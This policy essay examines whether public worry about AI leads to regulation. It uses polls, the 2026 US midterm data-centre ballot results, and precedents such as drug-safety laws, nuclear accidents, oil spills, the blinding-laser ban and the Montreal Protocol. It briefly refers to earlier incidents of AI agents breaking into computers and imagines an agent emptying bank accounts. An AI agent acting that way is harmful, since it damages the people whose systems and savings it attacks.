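Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which is called agreement bias. Asking how far someone agrees that AI requires regulation encourages this bias, whereas asking them to choose between two proposals does not. Bryson Gillette's survey, which had people rate several approaches to advanced AI separately, shows signs of it. More respondents supported regulating AI like software, which companies can usually release without anyone's permission, than supported the immediate pause. Nearly two-thirds supported the pause,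 so more than a quarter must have supported both. A few may have wanted a pause first and light rules later, but that does not explain the answers of respondents who work in AI. Their favourite approach was heavy regulation, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

Careless answers are a related problem. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction in a question about news sources to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and about 39% of respondents did not follow it. This did not undermine the conclusions, because the preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who followed the instruction.

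People can also support restrictions in a poll without giving anything up. Many people who want proof of safety before companies build expert-level AI also hope it will cure diseases, and Bryson Gillette did not ask how long they would be willing to wait for the cures.

Wording matters most when a question omits the main opposing argument. People asked only whether AI is moving too fast have no reason to think about China or economic growth. When AP-NORC asked about priorities, most people called economic growth highly important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Reuters/Ipsos set safety against staying ahead of other countries, and respondents favored safety by 50 points. But the poll's phrase "safely and responsibly" is easy to agree with, and respondents didn't have to accept that another country would take the lead.

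The University of Maryland survey partly answers this objection. Respondents read briefings checked by experts from both sides. These included the arguments that too much caution would hurt innovation and that private firms can deal with risks faster than the government. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, but nearly four in five still wanted the government test. Most people who support regulation would therefore probably still support it after hearing the case against it, though it is unknown whether they would pay for it.

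### Does concern reach votes?

AI was a campaign issue in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, mainly because of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the same total, 56%, but for "AI and data centers". If NBC asked about both at once, the poll can't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of autonomous agents.

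CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because NBC and CBS may well have used the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that the firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets at once.

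Voters can also easily call something a major factor, since they can name as many as they like. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on President Trump and stresses frustration with the economy. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial. Republicans' behaviour is more informative. Most told exit pollsters that they did not want a new data centre in their area, but most still voted for Republican candidates, even though opposition to data centres was mainly a Democratic theme.

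AI can hardly decide people's votes if they see no difference between the parties on it. In the AP-NORC poll before the election, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

Individual candidates' results don't settle whether voters want AI restricted. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster" and counted 13 boosters among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published. This would suggest that voters punished boosters only if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek counted only the losers. Republicans were losing for other reasons that night. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas turned against data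 centres during the year and said the state would stop issuing permits for them, but he lost too. His opponent called the halt a pause "in name only", and voters may not have believed him.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The exit poll supports a mandate to do something, but it doesn't show whether voters wanted cheaper electricity, protection for jobs or limits on what AI agents may do.

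### The data-centre votes

Voters decided directly on data centres in 41 local contests and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to a count for Ballotpedia, a reference work on American elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| What was on the ballot | Result | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Passed | 5 |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | Passed | 12 |
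| Six-month moratorium | Passed | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | Passed | 5 |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | Passed | 2 |
| Non-binding statement in favour | Failed | 7 |
| Rezoning or other steps that would help a project | Failed | 6 |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | Failed | 1 |

These results carry more weight than any poll. Twenty of the measures were bans or moratoriums, which are binding and at the top of the ladder of responses. The margins were often wide, with 76% and 77% in favour of bans in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard. Voters may also have given up local tax revenue, since CBS polling earlier in the year found that more people expected data centres to help it than to hurt it. They also seem to have voted this way despite a well-funded campaign against the measures. Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning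 side, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

But the 41 contests are not a fair sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people organise where opposition is already strong. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that data-centre regulation was absent from most ballots, although it featured in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

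The votes are even weaker evidence about autonomous AI. A data centre disturbs its neighbours in ways they can see and hear, whether its computers run an AI agent or stream films. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists electricity demand, the size of the buildings and a say for the community among the issues voters focused on. Many of the measures apply only above a power threshold, typically 25 megawatts. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

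Opposition to AI data centres was also strong before the July incidents. A Gallup survey in May, cited by Newsweek, found that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community. In the November exit poll, 76% of voters did. Gallup surveyed adults and the exit poll surveyed only people who voted, so the difference doesn't prove that opposition rose. But the two results suggest that most of the opposition was not caused by agents breaking into computers.

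General unease about AI probably played some part. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Distrust of AI may lead people to oppose data centres, or the causation may run the other way. In either case, the ban they voted for restricts land use. People in Urbana can still use an AI agent that runs on servers in another state, and the agent needs no more human approval than it did before the ban.

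## When has visible harm produced new rules?

In 2023, most American voters wanted AI development to slow down, but a law can come years after the public first wants it, or never. Disasters have sometimes ended the delay. The US Congress passed major laws on drugs in 1938 and 1962 and on oil spills in 1990, each time after highly visible harm increased support for an existing proposal. In other cases, thousands or even millions of people died and few preventive rules followed. Yet one accident that injured nobody changed how the United States runs its nuclear power stations.

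### How an event becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when new laws can pass in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it. Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream consists of the troubles that compete for politicians' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that experts, officials and campaigners have worked out. The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest groups want and what politicians take the public mood to be. When the three come together, a policy window opens and a law can pass.

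Suppose parents have complained for years about a dangerous crossing, and a town engineer has long had a plan for traffic lights. The council ignores both until a car hits a child a month before an election. Councillors can no longer avoid the problem, the plan is ready, and the election gives them a reason to act. Without the plan, they might only put up a warning sign.

Politicians can learn of a problem from statistics or from complaints about existing programmes, but Kingdon thought such evidence often needed a push from a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event. Birkland (1997) tightened Kingdon's loose definition in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm, or reveal possible future harm, to a particular place or community. The public and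 policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will move politicians to act.

An event can meet Birkland's definition by revealing future harm without doing any, so a warning shot could qualify, though it might not lead to a rule. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes how interest groups organise after an event, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. His later book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) lists conditions for turning attention into policy: media coverage, salience for a large part of the public, groups that campaign on the issue, and ideas developed before the event. Visible damage helps with the first two conditions.

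DeLeo and colleagues explain that governments have a fairly short window to act before the media and the public turn to something else, and that interest tends to fall once people see what the solutions would cost. They also cite research on floods in which single events seldom opened such a window, but repeated experience of the same problem did.

### Seven events and what followed

The last column of the table lists what officials or campaigners already had when the event occurred.

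| Event | Harm | Main response | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, September–October 1937 | 105 deaths | US drug law, 25 June 1938 | A bill introduced in June 1933 |
| Thalidomide, late 1950s | Thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia | US drug amendments, October 1962 | A pending bill |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | No deaths or injuries | Tighter US nuclear oversight | A regulator with power over every plant |
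| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | More than 30 immediate deaths, fallout across Europe | Two treaties within five months | An international nuclear agency |
| Exxon Valdez, 24 March 1989 | Nearly 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Proposals blocked for 14 years |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | An accident with the same top severity rating as Chernobyl | Non-binding action plan | The treaties made after Chernobyl |
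| Covid-19, from December 2019 | Millions of deaths | Relief laws in 2020, a treaty in 2025 | International health rules, revised after an earlier epidemic |

### A poisoned medicine and a waiting bill

In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the American food and drug law of 1906. It took five years to pass. Cavers, who had helped to draft the bill, explains why in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Nearly every member of Congress had food, drug or cosmetics businesses in their district, and newspapers feared losing advertising revenue. President Roosevelt favoured the bill but gave other laws priority.

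In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that cured streptococcal infections. The drug was dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the product for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and no law required it to. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how Food and Drug Administration inspectors tracked down nearly all of the rest. They could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act.

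The deaths changed what the bill contained as well as when it passed. The 1933 drafters had left out any general licensing system, and Cavers later judged that Congress would not have accepted one. After the deaths, Congress added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, which came close to requiring a licence for new drugs.

Congress might have passed a law even without the disaster. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, because companies feared they would lose their customers' goodwill if they killed the bill, so they tried to weaken it instead. The Food and Drug Law Institute is less sure. Its *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) calls it difficult to say how long the law would have taken without public support, or whether it could have passed.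 According to Ballentine, the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled. The deaths therefore probably explain when the law passed and why it had a section on new drugs, more than why there was a law at all.

The role of the public is also uncertain. FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* credits a public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress, but Cavers complains that the public hardly knew about it. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the agency to ask what had become of the bill. Both accounts could be right if the poisonings outraged people who weren't following the bill, while officials and organised women's groups linked the poisonings to the bill for Congress.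 If so, a disaster can help people who already want a particular law to get it passed, even without mass demand for that law.

Other medicines had killed people before 1937 without changing the law. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the country that dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness for years, and that cinchophen, a rheumatism drug that damaged the liver, had also killed people. Doctors saw these injuries one at a time over long periods. The elixir killed more than a hundred people within weeks, and investigators could trace every death to one product from one company. This fits Birkland's emphasis on sudden and concentrated harm, and suggests that governments do not respond to harm in proportion to the number of victims.

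### Harm in other countries

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes thousands of horrific birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused in Europe and Australia. The United States largely escaped, and Ballentine credits the section on new drugs that Congress had added in 1938. Congress still tightened the law in October 1962, passing a pending bill that required companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe.

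A requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug worked as a sedative. The birth defects created urgency, and Congress used that urgency to pass a measure that dealt partly with a different problem. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready when the policy window opened, and it did not have to match the event closely.

The chemical leak that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 had a similar effect on American law. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, records that a year later the US House of Representatives voted 212–211 to make American polluters publicly report their emissions of very dangerous chemicals. Deaths in one country can therefore lead to rules in another, although this measure passed by one vote and only required disclosure.

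### An oil spill and the limits of agreement

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989. Congress had been unable to agree on oil spill legislation for 14 years, and Birkland attributes the end of the deadlock to public outrage over the visible damage. Kahn estimates that from 1989 to 1991 the *New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than would be expected from the volume of major spills.

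In November 1989 the House passed its oil spill bill by 375 votes to 5, but members were closely divided over how strict it should be. The day before, they had voted 213–207 to remove the limit on what a shipowner would have to pay after a spill caused by ordinary negligence. On the day the bill passed, they rejected a nearly identical amendment by 197 votes to 185. An AI disaster could likewise make a bill politically impossible to oppose while leaving legislators divided over which restrictions it should contain.

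### Three Mile Island: two readings

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died or was injured, so this is the closest of the seven events to a near miss.

In one reading, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed a great deal. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, about 140,000 people left the area, and a commission appointed by President Carter prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning. Nuclear companies set up their own inspection body that December, and regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. In polls cited by Kahn, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after it, while opposition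 rose from 30% to 45%.

Birkland finds that the Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, because its effects were hard to see and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power. House votes support his finding. The House voted 350–10 to give the regulator another $5 million for training inspectors. Then, in November 1979, it voted 254–135 against a six-month halt to new construction permits, even though the halt would have affected at most eight plants.

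The two readings are compatible because Birkland was mainly interested in the political agenda, while most of the changes came from the regulator and the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over the plants and did not need a majority in Congress. It stopped issuing construction permits on its own initiative while it studied the accident. A scare without victims may be enough to tighten restrictions where an agency has the power to act, but not enough to create that power. It is harder to say how many reactors were cancelled because of the accident, since new safety rules also made plants more expensive and companies had other reasons to give up on them.

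### Chernobyl, Fukushima and Covid-19

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on two binding treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance after them. The Option Space, a newsletter, attributes this speed to several conditions. The fallout crossed borders, nobody could doubt where it came from, and the Soviet leadership was becoming more open. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the Soviet Union as a member, also had experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Without the agency, according to the newsletter, governments would have had to find a forum that both sides in the Cold War trusted, which could have taken years.

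However, neither treaty restricted building or running reactors. Notification is a form of incident reporting on the ladder of responses. The United States did not become stricter about its own reactors either. In July 1987 the House voted 300 to 119 against a proposal to make the owners of nuclear plants fully compensate the victims of an accident.

*The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that after Chernobyl, Swedish voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The study compared municipalities that had received different amounts of radioactive caesium, largely because of the weather, and adjusted for earlier views on nuclear power. The accident therefore changed Kingdon's politics stream as well as drawing attention to a problem.

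The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding international action plan. One possible reason is that the treaties adopted after Chernobyl in 1986 had already filled the most obvious gap in international law. Another is that most of the harm stayed within Japan, so other governments had less reason to demand commitments.

Covid-19 had far more victims than any of the other six events. DeLeo and colleagues found that it dominated the news and the agenda of Congress, and got much more attention than earlier outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to it, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for tests, loans, sick leave and unemployment benefits, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. The researchers argue that Covid-19 fit Birkland's definition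 poorly, because it spread over months, affected the whole world, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. Their count ends during the emergency, so it doesn't show whether Congress later turned to prevention.

Members of the World Health Organization eventually agreed on prevention, adopting a binding Pandemic Agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. The Option Space notes that the treaty has no direct enforcement authority, that the United States does not take part, and that countries have not yet agreed how to share samples of dangerous pathogens. It also suggests that the dispute over the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 made cooperation harder. Investigators may have similar trouble working out why an AI agent did something harmful, particularly if its developer, the company that deployed it and an attacker all influenced its actions.

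### Counting disasters that changed nothing

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* says scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. One of the usual examples is Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped bring about the American food law of 1906. But the novel described conditions that had existed for years, and if it counts as a tragedy, the term is broad enough to cover something that preceded almost any law.

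Lists of famous disasters also cannot show how often disasters lead to change, because those that changed nothing seldom become famous. Matejova's *Silver Linings*, for example, examines how oil spills brought about change by studying three of "the most impactful" in recent history, including the Exxon Valdez. This is a reasonable way to learn how change happens. A fairer test of how often it happens would be to take all disasters above some size and check what governments did afterwards.

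*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether countries that had unusually bad years for natural hazards went on to improve their disaster policies more than other countries did. It used a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazard events since 1970 to measure how unusual the years from 2007 to 2011 had been for each of 85 countries. It then measured how far each country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015, using progress reports in which governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities.

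The relationship between disasters and policy change was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers measured disasters by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their long-term average. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase, while Japan reported no change despite the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident.

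These results are a limited guide to AI. Governments graded themselves, and the scores covered general disaster policy, so they would miss a new rule for nuclear plants. Voters angry about a poisonous medicine can also demand that the government restrict the company that sold it, but no company is responsible for an earthquake. The study is strong evidence that governments do not automatically learn from disasters, but weaker evidence about how they respond to disasters caused by an industry.

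### How legislators vote afterwards

Kahn studied mainly industrial disasters, which are closer to AI in this respect. He examined 15 House votes that followed Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez spill and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. He compared them with votes on other environmental bills, allowing for each member's usual position. On average, members were less likely to support the bills tied to disasters. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more supportive.

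Kahn's explanation, reported in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), is that environmentalists take advantage of disasters to propose bolder laws, which moderates then reject. Even if this is right, disasters could still lead to stronger regulation, because a bold bill that passes narrowly can do more than a mild one that passes easily. Kahn's choice of votes also matters, because it included only those that an environmental campaign group had rated as important, which left out the 350–10 vote on nuclear inspectors and the 375–5 vote on oil spills.

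The results of the 15 votes also differed by subject, with the environmental side winning only one of the seven on nuclear power but seven of the eight on chemicals and oil. Fifteen votes are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Birkland's view that an event has less effect when people have already taken sides. The amount of damage could equally explain the difference, since Three Mile Island had no victims and Chernobyl was far away. AI was not yet as divisive as nuclear power in 2026 polls, in which majorities in both parties wanted human control, so Congress might be more open to persuasion after a serious AI accident than it was after Three Mile Island.

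Two studies found that legislators became more supportive of environmental regulation after natural disasters harmed their own constituents. *Climate-related natural disasters and voting behavior*, which covers 44 years of US Senate votes, found that senators supported environmental laws more after unusual human losses in their states, but not after unusual economic losses. The effect lasted about two years. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (2019) found that members of Congress from districts hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation the following year. This change persisted, but it came mostly from members with safe seats and strong environmental records, and it was associated with a loss of votes at the next election.

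Legislators might likewise respond less to an AI agent that empties thousands of bank accounts than to one that causes a dozen deaths, even though both would be serious harms. But the finding may not carry over to AI, because the senators were voting on climate and pollution, and flood losses may seem less like a company's fault than stolen savings would.

### Whether a disaster is necessary

These studies cannot establish that regulation needs a disaster, because they start from disasters and leave out rules made without one. Nohrstedt and colleagues' data suggest it might not. Of their 85 countries, 63 reported better policies in the second period, and those with unusually severe disasters were no more likely to do so than the rest. All 85 had joined an international programme that set goals and requested regular reports, and this may have improved policies more than the disasters did.

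American drug law also grew between its two famous disasters. *History of Federal Regulation* lists the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951, which concerned prescription drugs, and later laws on pesticides (1954), food additives (1958) and colour additives (1960). Few people connect any of these laws with a catastrophe, although smaller harms may have prompted some of them. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after scientists discovered a hole in it, without waiting for a disaster with identifiable victims.

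## Which technologies were restricted before they did serious harm?

The ozone agreement of 1987 came before visible harm. Scientists and governments have also restricted gene splicing, blinding weapons, human cloning and genetically modified crops because of the harm they might cause.

| Technology | Evidence at the time | Who asked for limits | Who stood to lose | How binding | How long it lasted |
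|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Early experiments, no injuries | The scientists doing the work | The same scientists | Voluntary, then a condition of federal grants | Mostly gone by about 1982 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes and a sales leaflet | Sweden, the Red Cross, campaigners | A few armies and arms makers | Treaty on use and transfer | Still in force |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | One cloned sheep | Governments and ethicists | Very few people | National laws and a European treaty | Still in force |
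| Genetically modified crops in Europe, about 1999 | Disputed studies | Several governments, environmental groups | Seed companies, American exporters | Refusal to approve, without a law | Until 2004 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1978 and 1987 | A hypothesis, then measurements | Scientists, some governments | Chemical companies | National bans, then a treaty | Strengthened since |

Successes like these are rare, at least for weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons since ancient times and concludes that countries usually compete without such restraint.

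### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to other DNA. A colleague worried that the joined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off. In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene.

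In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied.

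In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The lowest level required only ordinary laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

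Politicians proposed laws, but none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The guidelines worked without a law because NIH funded nearly all the research and could withdraw the money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and NIH penalised him through his grants. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, though some submitted their plans voluntarily.

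No harm appeared, and NIH loosened the rules from 1979. By about 1982, local institutions handled the little oversight that remained. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, estimates that the episode delayed it by two or three years at most. His estimate appears in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, who was more critical and thought the Asilomar rules had made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Strict early rules can therefore slow the search for evidence, just as Casper and colleagues say waiting does.

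### A weapon that no army had used

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, but for years few governments took an interest. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an account of the campaign by a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross who took part in it. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter again in 1986, most countries thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one of them, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

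Blinding laser weapons reached the market in 1995. A Chinese company offered one at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet that it would injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was about to buy one that could blind a person a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign to ban such weapons, because they ended governments' indifference and showed that the weapons would spread quickly.

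At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose any agreement on blinding lasers. It reversed its position on 1 September, after a report by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports a senior Pentagon official's explanation that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser, a programme expected to cost $250 million, and governments adopted the ban in Vienna that October. The ban took effect on 30 July 1998 (*Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998).

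The treaty forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers aimed at optical equipment, as well as range-finders and other lasers that blind by accident. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, and the negotiators left out the production ban.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* claims that nobody has produced blinding laser weapons or used them in war. The claim about production is too strong, since Arkin reports that the United States sent two prototype laser systems to the Gulf War, though its troops never fired them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, doubts that the ban on these weapons is a good model for others, but agrees that no member broke it in its first twenty years.

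### Cloning and genetically modified crops

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning people the same way would probably have caused many miscarriages and sick babies. By the end of the year UNESCO's members had declared that human cloning should not be permitted, and in 1998 European governments opened a binding treaty against it for signature. Many countries passed their own bans.

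Governments banned human cloning partly because of the risk to babies, but many people would reject it even if it were safe, so the bans are weak evidence that governments act early on danger alone. There was also no industry to resist the bans. Countries still failed to agree on a worldwide treaty. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that covered only cloning to produce a child, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

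European governments restricted genetically modified crops less formally. The European Union approved a few in the 1990s, but in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. This stopped approvals, although no law required it. Seed companies and North American farmers lost sales. European shoppers gave up little, because the crops had been altered mainly to help farmers.

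Mad cow disease had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food. Walters criticises governments for telling the public that beef was safe while evidence mounted that the disease was passing to people. The disease had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but regulators who called the crops safe were less credible than they would have been ten years earlier. Approvals of the crops resumed in 2004 under new rules, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay.

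### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer. They argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone would let more of the sun's ultraviolet light reach the ground, causing more skin cancer.

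The first restrictions on CFCs targeted spray cans. Oregon banned CFCs in them in 1975, and the manufacturer SC Johnson announced that year that it would stop using the gases, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) timeline *Ozone Protection* (2007). In January 1978, Sweden became the first country to ban CFC sprays, according to EarthSky. American companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols that October. The US ban exempted some inhaled medicines, insecticides and aircraft maintenance products, and left refrigerators and air conditioners for a later decision, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

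That decision did not come for years. EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone* explains that good substitutes were hard to find, and that most other countries did not restrict CFCs because predictions of ozone loss were uncertain and nobody had observed any. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation throughout. In March 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs.

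Two months later Joseph Farman and his British colleagues reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Nobody lives there permanently, and no one could name a person the thinning had harmed. But scientists had now measured a loss they had previously only predicted, and it was larger than they had expected. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), they agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

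Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. An expedition over Antarctica reported strong evidence of this only about two weeks after the signing. Governments could move quickly because much of the groundwork was already done. The Option Space points out that the United Nations Environment Programme had built a forum for negotiations and that Secretary of State George Shultz, convinced by the science, won over an administration that disliked regulation.

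The Option Space also credits DuPont, a leading CFC maker, which it says had developed profitable substitutes and begun to support regulation. That support was limited at best. In a 1988 letter quoted by OpenMind, DuPont's president told the US Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The company may have been willing to accept modest limits but not deep ones. The treaty allowed for such reluctance by starting with partial cuts that governments could later deepen. They did, and have now phased out 98% of ozone-destroying substances compared with 1990.

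### What made early limits possible

Most of these limits were narrow. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) says that major military powers could accept the laser ban once Sweden and others agreed to confine it to weapons aimed at people. But a narrow rule can be easy to evade. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Limits that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others also collapsed in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a complete ban on a clearly defined weapon usually holds better than complicated rules about its use.

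Restrictions are easier to adopt when few people lose from them, but governments have sometimes acted against powerful interests. CFC makers had a great deal to lose, and they delayed limits for about a decade but did not prevent them.

Regulators restricted CFCs in spray cans years before refrigerators because spray cans had ready substitutes. Armies likewise gave up permanently blinding lasers more easily because they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. Gene splicing had no substitute, so researchers waited a few months, which is much easier for a scientist than for a company whose customers already rely on its product.

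Expert agreement seems less necessary. Sweden and the United States banned CFC sprays while scientists were still unsure how much ozone CFCs would destroy, and European governments blocked genetically modified crops although many scientists saw no special danger in them. Agreement mattered most for recombinant DNA, because the experts themselves had to stop work.

An existing forum saves time but does not guarantee an agreement. The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which were maiming civilians in many countries. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, the conference completed only the laser agreement. Landmines did far more visible harm, but armies already owned and used them. The same forum has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and *Handle With Care* (2022) reports that the forum's latest review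 conference had again failed to reach consensus. Crootof had expected this. She considered twelve traits that make a weapons ban likely to succeed and thought that only one, public campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

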